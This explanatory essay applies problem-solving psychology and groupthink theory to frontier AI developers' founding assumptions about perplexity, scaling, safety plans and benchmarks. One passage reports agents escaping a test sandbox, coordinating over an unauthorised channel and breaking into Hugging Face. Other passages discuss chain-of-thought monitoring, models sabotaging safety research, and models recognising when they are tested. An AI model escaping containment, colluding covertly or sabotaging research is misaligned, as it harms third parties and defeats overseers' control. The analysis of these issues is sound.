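# Revising Founding Assumptions in Frontier AI: Problem Representations, Groupthink and High-Stakes Technical Bets

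## What are a problem representation, a technical bet and groupthink?

A problem representation is the way a person or group describes a problem, including what counts as the goal, the options, the relevant facts and a solution. The idea comes from the psychology of problem solving, but it also applies to organisations, and it matters a great deal in those that commit large sums to one technical plan. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, spend billions of dollars on a particular view of how to build these models and keep them safe. If that view is wrong, good engineering will not make the plan work, because the engineers take the view as their starting point. Psychologists and organisational researchers have long asked whether people inside a programme can notice such a mistake, and the other terms in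 this section come mostly from their work.

### Problem representations

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave the idea its standard form. They wrote computer programs that solved problems in logic and chess, and compared the programs' steps with what people said aloud while working on the same problems. Their 1971 summary of that research, *Human Problem Solving*, distinguishes the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is the solver's own version. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes a problem space as consisting of a mental representation of the problem, a goal, and the set of actions the solver will consider. The solver searches this space by imagining an action, judging where it leads, and backing up if the result looks bad. The solver never considers an action outside the set, even one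 that would have worked well.

Two people can represent the same problem in very different spaces. In Simon and Newell's example, the organisers of a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants want to pair the players so as to play as few matches as possible. Searching all the possible draws is hopeless. The organisers could count the matches in a single draw round by round (54 + 27 + 14 + 7 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 108), but they still wouldn't know whether another draw would need fewer. They could instead count the losers. Each match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players have to be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches.

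A new representation can also settle a question on which people's intuitions differ. In *Problem Solving*, Pizlo asks whether a hiker who walks up a trail one day and down it the next passes some spot at the same time on both days. People disagree, and both sides find their answer hard to explain. Picturing the two trips as two hikers on the same day, one going up while the other comes down, shows that the answer is yes, because the hikers have to meet somewhere.

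The example that best fits a large technical programme is the mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. An 8 × 8 board is missing two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the board?

The 31 dominoes have the same total area as the 62 squares, so it is natural to start laying them. Every attempt fails, usually with a couple of squares left over. But there are a great many arrangements, and a failed one looks the same whether a covering is hard to find or doesn't exist. Someone could keep trying for weeks, get fairly good at it, and think each evening that they had nearly succeeded.

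Counting colours ends the matter:

1. Number the rows and columns from 1 to 8. Call a square black if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and white if they add up to an odd one.
2. Neighbouring squares have sums that differ by one, so each domino covers one black square and one white square, wherever it lies.
3. It follows that 31 dominoes always cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones.
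4. The missing corners have sums of 1 + 1 = 2 and 8 + 8 = 16, so both were black. The board has 30 black squares left and 32 white ones.

No arrangement can work. Most boards have the colours printed on them, but someone who thinks of the task as fitting shapes into an area has no reason to count the squares of each colour.

Extra effort within the old description doesn't help much, even for a machine. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote the puzzle in formal logic as a test for theorem-proving programs. With resolution, a standard method of automated proof, the work needed on his version grows exponentially as the board gets larger. Counting colours is a better representation, but it has limits too. It settles every case in which exactly two squares are removed, because the mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that a covering always exists when the two have different colours.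 If more squares are removed, a board can have equal numbers of each colour and still have no covering.

The puzzle also illustrates two kinds of mistake. A solver who forgets about the missing corners and asks for 32 dominoes has made an error within a representation, and anyone who checks the sum will find it. An error of representation is harder to catch. Suppose another solver works out that 31 dominoes have the same area as 62 squares and concludes that they will fit. The solver has calculated the wrong thing, and a colleague who checks the arithmetic will only confirm that it is correct.

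Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary and conjectural answers to how people move from a bad representation to a good one. In their laboratory, people mostly adopted the description in the task instructions. Simon and Newell also suggested that information picked up during the work might lead people to change the problem space, but they based this on common sense and had no direct evidence that people used such information. Four decades later, Ohlsson still called the theory seriously incomplete, partly because it did not explain where problem spaces come from.

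A good representation does not guarantee a solution. Simon and Newell rejected the claim that the real work is over once a solver has chosen a problem space. People who had solved one chess problem or number puzzle already had a suitable space for the next one, but they still had to work to solve it. A programme can likewise describe its problem correctly and fail through bad execution.

### Correcting actions and correcting assumptions

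Chris Argyris, who studied organisations at Harvard, drew a similar distinction for companies. He gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, correcting errors without anyone reconsidering the setting. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, calls this single-loop learning. Asking whether 68 degrees is the right temperature would be double-loop learning. Argyris and Donald Schön worked out the organisational version in 1978. As Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning* summarises it, a single-loop correction lets an organisation keep its present policies and objectives, while a double-loop correction changes its policies, objectives or norms.

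This distinction closely matches the checkerboard example. Single-loop learning is enough to repair a wrong calculation, but repairing a wrong representation requires double-loop learning.

Argyris thought that nearly all learning in organisations was single-loop, and that budgets, audits and quality checks existed to support it. He thought errors became much harder to find and correct when the objectives themselves needed re-examining, or when a person or department was going to get into trouble. He describes a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They were sure that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. Argyris doubted it but helped them get both. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained, hidden in the new financial system and more difficult to discuss than before. This is a single case with no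 comparison, reported by the adviser who had predicted the outcome. The distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning is useful whether or not Argyris was right about how rarely organisations manage the second.

### Technical bets and founding assumptions

A technical bet is a large, hard-to-reverse commitment to one technical approach before it is known to work. For example, a company might build a factory for a new type of battery before anybody has made the battery last more than a month. Most of the company's beliefs about the project could turn out false without much harm. If it expects the factory to open in March and it opens in June, the company loses some money but the plan goes on. A founding assumption is a belief that the plan cannot survive without, such as the belief that somebody can make the battery last.

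Somebody usually has to make a technical bet before there is proof, so a sensible bet can lose. The worry is that a bet may lead to escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Persistence alone doesn't qualify, since many projects that eventually worked went through bad years first. The checkerboard suggests why people inside a project find it hard to tell persistence from escalation. Someone laying dominoes treats a failed attempt as a reason to try another arrangement, and counts it as evidence against the whole enterprise only after beginning to suspect that the board cannot be covered.

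### Groupthink

One person working alone could make the mistakes described so far. Groups face a further difficulty, popularly called groupthink. The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952, and the Yale psychologist Irving Janis gave it its present meaning in the early 1970s. It refers to the poor decisions that result when members of a group strive for agreement at the expense of critical appraisal. Janis developed the idea from disasters in American foreign policy, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

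Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members have an illusion of invulnerability and never question the morality of their own side. They explain warnings away and think of their opponents as weak, wicked or stupid. People with doubts censor themselves, the others take their silence for agreement, and members press anyone who objects to be loyal. Some members, whom Janis called mindguards, take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the rest. Janis thought a close-knit group would end up like this only if something else was present as well, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who announces a preference before the discussion starts, or severe stress.

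Later researchers have disputed and reworked parts of the theory. The term groupthink describes a process, and a bad process can still reach a true conclusion. Suppose a committee is considering the mutilated checkerboard, and its chair declares that no covering exists, gives no reason, and bullies everyone into agreeing. The committee is right, even though it shows several of Janis's symptoms. Another committee, with members who speak freely and hear all objections patiently, might show none of those symptoms and still wrongly conclude from the matching areas that a covering must exist.

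Signs of groupthink give an outsider a reason to discount a group's consensus, but they don't support the opposite view. If the members would have agreed whether or not the plan was sound, their agreement is not evidence about the plan, and the outsider should judge the plan on whatever other evidence there is.

Janis also proposed remedies for groupthink. He advised groups to appoint a devil's advocate. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against a plan whatever they believe, whereas authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. He wanted groups to invite outside experts to question the members' ideas. A strategy red team, a group charged with attacking a plan's assumptions, is a more organised form of this. (Most red teams in AI companies instead test a product for faults, for instance by trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model.) He also advised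 organisations to set several independent groups to work on the same problem. Because those groups may all share one problem representation, parallel approaches go further. They are different routes to the same goal, which a funder supports at the same time until evidence shows which is better.

### How a frontier model is made

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and code. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives what he calls a simplified account of the whole sequence: build a large computer, pretrain a model on it, then use other techniques to draw out the abilities that the model already has. In reinforcement learning, one of those techniques, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and the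 developer's software rewards success, which makes similar attempts more likely.

Developers can follow pretraining with a single number, log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text or code that they have held out of its training. Lower is better. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would get 0. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and the later GPT-4 at about 0.91. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

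Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that those figures were measured on a fixed snapshot of company code. Another company's figure would therefore not be directly comparable. The figures also don't measure what later stages add. As Mint's *Explained* reports, Pachocki notes that letting a model reason in writing greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity.

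That written reasoning is the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it produces before it answers. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking those steps for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A person can check them, but at scale the developer will use another model. How well the method works depends on how closely the written steps match what actually produces the model's behaviour.

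Developers also publish safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for in its models, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards it intends to apply as those capabilities appear. Anthropic can change its policy, and other companies don't have to follow it. Pachocki has proposed shared limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of such a milestone. Developers can also bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its models and staff.

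## What do frontier AI developers take for granted?

Frontier AI developers have put many of their founding assumptions in writing, so outsiders can ask what evidence would count against each one. OpenAI has published the most explicit account of where capability comes from, and Google DeepMind has published the most explicit list of assumptions about safety. On strategy, OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that people who worry about AI's dangers should be among those building it.

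### Intelligence as prediction

Jakub Pachocki thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pretraining. In an essay he published through OpenAI on 22 November 2026, he describes this stage as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor.

Compression and prediction amount to the same task. A program that compresses text gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and the ideal code for a token to which a model gives probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits long. A model with log-perplexity $L$, in natural logarithms, therefore needs on average $L/\ln 2$ bits per token. At GPT-3.5's score of 0.99, a billion tokens of OpenAI's code would shrink to about 179 megabytes, and at 0.76 to about 137. (A real compressor would also have to store the model, which these figures leave out.)

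Pachocki adds that new abilities appear as the number falls:

| Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.80 | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | further abilities, as yet unknown |

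OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year before the results at 0.76. The Free Press Journal reports that after an upgrade to a model at that level, answers arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is an extrapolation. A model in that range would, on average, be about as unsure of each next token as someone calling a coin toss. Pachocki says he doesn't know what such a model could do, and that OpenAI may not be testing for those capabilities.

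Nobody could have predicted the right-hand column. Pachocki concedes this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, made the same point in a remark quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The assumption is therefore hard to refute, because it implies that something new will appear but not what. It would count against the assumption if a model reached a log-perplexity of 0.68 and could do nothing that a model at 0.76 couldn't. So would growth in abilities while log-perplexity stayed the same, at least if the assumption is meant to explain the main source of progress.

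Models' abilities grew for almost three years while log-perplexity barely changed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published curve hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The curve starts to fall again with GPT-5.3 and has dropped a long way by GPT-6.2. Pachocki explains the flat stretch by saying that GPT-4 could already reason productively in writing, and that the later techniques drew that ability out. He may be right, but after almost any improvement, one can say that the earlier model already had the ability.

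The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The newer one tends to make longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected graph would understate progress after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data.

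A weaker version of the claim has better support. In comparisons of publicly available models, average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as the models compress text better. Results on individual tasks are much less regular, and on many tasks performance stays flat, jumps or gets worse as models improve at prediction.

Pachocki himself concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2. The weakness that matters most for testing his assumption is the unknown floor, which Mint quotes him on at length. The average loss has two parts,

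$$L = H + D,$$

where $H$ is the unpredictability of the data themselves and $D$ is the model's avoidable error. Nobody knows $H$. If it were 0.60, a fall in $L$ from 0.70 to 0.65 would halve the avoidable error. If it were 0.20, the same fall would remove only a tenth of it. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten near the floor while small gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. A flattening curve could therefore mean that the approach was running out or that it was about to pay off, and the people watching it would be in much the same position as someone laying dominoes on the mutilated checkerboard.

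### A shared number and a shared limit

Pachocki wants developers to base their shared limits on perplexity and other measurements, and to set further limits once they reach the monitoring milestone for the first ones.

The obvious difficulty is comparing companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,800, the log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.56, and the second company appears far closer to any fixed limit. Defenders of the proposal, including the computer scientist Boaz Barak, replied that developers could easily adjust for this. One way would be to divide the total loss by characters instead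 of tokens, though Davidmanheim does not attribute that suggestion to them.

In a small trial, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, a Chinese news report. Companies can evidently share a test when they want to, but the score may not mean the same thing for models trained differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who caution that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

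Much of Pachocki's proposal is still unspecified. He gives no first limit and no date, and the 0.68 to 0.70 window is not his intended ceiling, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that he also does not specify how anyone would measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify it.

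Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers caps on computing power to limits on perplexity. He thinks a developer could make a model's predictions worse while barely hurting the abilities that matter, and could keep improving its algorithms while it waited. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, but he agrees that limiting pretraining alone is insufficient. OpenAI's history supports that point. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little below GPT-4's score, it would still have allowed the company's first reasoning models. Pachocki does ask for other measurements, and how well the limits worked would depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

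### Google DeepMind's five assumptions about safety

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan rests on five stated assumptions.

**The current paradigm continues.** They define the paradigm as large amounts of computation and data, used through learning and search, with algorithms that make that use more efficient. The assumption would be false if progress nearly stopped before AI became dangerous, or if a new paradigm replaced this one. Against a slowdown, they cite estimates that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's looks feasible by 2030, given the likely supply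 of power, chips and data.

Shah and colleagues argue against expecting a new paradigm because the present one has a head start in money and trained people, developers won't want to abandon their equipment, and no rival comes close. But money and trained people give developers reasons to stay with a paradigm whether or not a better one exists, and would also help explain why no rival has matured. Shah and colleagues admit that their argument is not decisive. They say that if progress slowed, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would the danger, and that if the paradigm changed, they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

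**AI has no human ceiling.** The best chess program in 2024 had an Elo rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which implies an expected score of nearly 99% for the program. Shah and colleagues found no principled argument that other abilities must stop at the human level. Evidence against their view would be systems in many fields levelling off near the best experts while developers kept adding computation.

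**Timelines are uncertain.** Shah and colleagues think AGI by 2030 is plausible. Because this is a claim about uncertainty, little except strong evidence that AGI is decades away could count against it. It still has a large effect on their plan, leading them to favour "anytime" measures, which a developer could quickly add to existing training, and to leave slower foundational research out of scope.

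**Progress may accelerate.** If AI systems automate AI research, better systems could produce better research, which would produce still better systems. Shah and colleagues use a growth model in which $A$ is the efficiency of AI software and $I$ is research effort:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and $\theta$ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers $c$, then $I = cA$, and the growth rate becomes $\theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each improvement then speeds up the next if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and slows it down if $\lambda$ is smaller.

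The evidence doesn't settle which is true. The best-documented case is computer chess, where one estimate of $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, a little below the critical value of 1. The median estimates in other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overestimate growth, but it holds the stock of computers fixed, which makes it underestimate growth. A ratio well below 1 for AI research itself would count against the assumption.

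**Capabilities grow roughly continuously.** Shah and colleagues mean continuity relative to computation, data and research effort, so the assumption allows very fast progress in calendar time. It also allows sudden improvements that aren't too large, too frequent or too general. For instance, a model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step, and any surprising improvement should be limited to a narrow skill. The assumption is important because it allows developers to test safety methods on today's models and find the faults before the next models arrive. A broad leap in ability after a modest increase in computation and effort would refute it.

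Pachocki's account doesn't fit easily with this one. He also describes a quantity that falls fairly smoothly, but he says that abilities nobody predicted appear along the way, and that OpenAI may not be looking for them. DeepMind's plan can handle those abilities if they are narrow, but a developer who doesn't know what they will be can't be sure of that.

### Leaving alignment research to AI

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety, since people alone could not keep up with systems that improve faster and faster. In the process they call bootstrapping, an aligned system helps align its successor, which helps align the next.

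Bootstrapping then depends on the early systems. DeepMind's plan includes a second line of defence against a misaligned model, which uses monitoring and restricted access much as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. But Shah and colleagues say this defence does not support bootstrapping. It aims to stop severe harm, and it wouldn't make a misaligned model try its best at research. Sabotage would also be hard to catch, because people may be unable to verify novel results. The expectation would be much less plausible if AI systems produced safety results that passed human review but later turned out to be wrong in important ways, or if checking such results took experts about as long as producing them.

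Pachocki is less hopeful. He thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining, where he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances could come "as soon as 2027". The Free Press Journal also reports that he expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Scientists at two leading companies thus agree that AI may speed up its own development, but disagree about whether safety research can keep pace. Pachocki's doubt that it can is a good part of why he wants limits, since developers would have less need to wait for safety research if it could keep up by itself.

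### Working at the frontier

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with AGI's effects on society. Anthropic made a fuller case in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), arguing that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. It added that some safety methods, such as having one model supervise another, work only when the models are good enough. Anthropic also argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for cautious developers to be among the leaders, where they can influence rivals and governments.

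The point about access is the strongest. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open models. Exame reports that an investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. Nobody could have learned this from small models. But the attack happened because a frontier developer built and ran those agents, and anyone who argues for building them has to count that harm too.

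There is also some evidence of influence. IT之家 reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, responded to Pachocki's essay by promising to share pretraining progress. Microsoft gave up little by making that promise. The evidence would be stronger if rivals followed a cautious developer in making a larger sacrifice, such as delaying a strong model. If they regularly took the chance to overtake, that would count against the claim.

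The premise that powerful AI is coming anyway is the hardest to test. Each developer can point to the others as proof. A test would have to compare what happens when a cautious leading developer takes part with what happens when it stays out, since its rivals might move more slowly without its research, talent and competition. No one can run that comparison. The premise also suits the companies' commercial interests, which doesn't make it false but is a reason to want better evidence for it.

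### Objections to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence. He estimates that by age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. Much of what the child knows about objects and how they move was never written down. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn, largely from sensory data, to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form. These systems would plan by searching through their predictions.

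LeCun also has a mathematical objection. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

$$P=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether errors are independent and irrecoverable.

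Shah and colleagues cite Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in support, although he is critical of language models. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods which use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Developers read that as an argument for scaling language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton placed language models closer to the methods that rely on human knowledge, because they start from an enormous stock of it. He thinks they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, have no real goal, and don't keep learning from the results of their actions. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

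Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist, objects less to prediction itself than to relying on more of it. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people, and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but may have a worse career than one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well.

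OpenAI's curve gives some support to both sides of this dispute. Pretraining had barely improved for years when Sutskever spoke, but it then improved sharply. Pachocki credits both long-term research and investment in computing power, so new research, and not size alone, seems to have revived pretraining.

DeepMind's first assumption could also hold even if LeCun and Sutton are right. Both propose systems that use learning, planning and a great deal of computation. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly enough to include such systems, and their examples of a real alternative are systems that hardly learn and emulations of human brains. But parts of a safety plan can depend on narrower features of current models. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model reasons in words, and LeCun's systems would plan in abstract representations that people could not read directly.

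### What the 2026 benchmarks settle

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a test of these objections. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. At the launch in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation later reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports 62.7% for Astra in September.

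FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on Epoch's corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The correction means the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but it can't account for a difference that large.

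These results show that LeCun's formula is not a practical limit. A model that solves hard mathematical problems over long chains of reasoning must be noticing and fixing many of its mistakes, so models can recover from errors. The results also show that systems built on language models can discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it.

Other parts of the objections still stand. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 the same day when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in front of it as it works. It clearly matters a lot how a system keeps track of what it has seen. Neither score shows that a model can keep learning from experience for months, as Sutton wants. Sutskever also can't tell from a high score whether a model generalises well or has had a lot of practice on similar problems. Neither test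 involves acting in the physical world, where LeCun expects language models to fall short.

The results don't confirm Pachocki's account either. Astra was trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how much each contributed can't be determined from its scores, so a supporter of Sutton could credit reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months challenges DeepMind's continuity assumption, as it appears to. Several models came in between, and judging the rise would require figures on computation and research effort that the companies don't publish in full.

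### Problems that are hard to see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, has a different complaint. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or lies in a common blind spot. Whether an AI system will help someone make a weapon is a legible problem. Dai is more interested in less legible problems, such as how an AI system should handle unsolved philosophical questions and how contact with very capable AI might corrupt human values.

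His argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem that they can see remains open.
2. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Problems that leaders can't see do not hold deployment back, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.
4. Work on highly legible problems may therefore do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, or may even increase it, while making a hidden problem visible is worth almost as much as solving it.

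He adds that problems which leaders can't see are often invisible to researchers and funders too, so few people work on them.

Dai's first step, that leaders will hold back a model when they can see problems with it, is the weak one. OpenAI did hold back in September 2026, when it dropped the release of Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Exame summarises. But in July 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", a very visible problem. If leaders go ahead despite visible problems, solving those problems doesn't bring deployment forward by much and still has its ordinary benefit.

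Another reply, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that work on visible problems can prepare researchers for later ones. They might have to learn to align present models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai answers that even then, some less legible problems may be safer and more valuable to work on.

Dai's distinction also applies to plans that are candid about their limits. Shah and colleagues leave goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They put structural risks, which are harms that arise between many people, companies and AI systems with no single one at fault, out of scope. A developer that prefers methods it can test on current models and quickly add to current training will still make most of its progress on problems that current models already display.

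## What have frontier AI developers changed their minds about, and why?

Frontier AI developers have publicly changed course several times since 2024, and five of those changes bear on the assumptions described above. They concern the route to more capable models, Anthropic's promise to pause, the speed of the whole industry, the isolation of test environments, and how far developers can trust a model's written reasoning. Some changed a company's problem representation, while others only replaced one tool with another that serves the same purpose.

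### The route to capability

For years OpenAI improved its models mainly by pretraining larger ones. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this changed. Each new GPT had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. In autumn 2024, press reports claimed that larger runs were no longer improving models enough, and in February 2025 GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5.

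Chips were also scarce. A training run that continued the old trend would have taken about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. OpenAI had, by You's estimate, around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and the run would have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for its customers and experiments.

By then OpenAI had another route. In September 2024 it had released an early version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has shown how much this added. He was the lead author of the 2020 research at OpenAI that popularised scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size, data and computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own pretraining curve on 4 December, twelve days after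 Pachocki's essay. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other three models but was less capable than both reasoning models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

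These figures help address Toby Ord's doubt about whether the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve is real. The tokenizer changed with GPT-4o, so the change can't explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss. OpenAI probably built all three on the same pretrained model, or nearly the same one. The tokenizer change could still have hidden an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4o's tokens are 5% longer on average. Its loss of 0.904 would then equal about 0.904/1.05 = 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. That improvement would be a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model. The tokenizer change could therefore have made the flat stretch look longer than it was, but it's unlikely to have created all of it.

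Reasoning models may not fully explain the faster progress of those years. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and connects this with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the speedup began five months before o1 came out.

Pretraining gains then picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the older rate and would take about one at the newer rate. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the steeper line is based on very few data points.

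According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computers, and only partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar explanation and thinks METR should have included it. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could run several larger trainings in quick succession on computers it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation. If it's right, the steep part of the curve may come from clearing a backlog, and it would be a mistake to assume that rate will continue.

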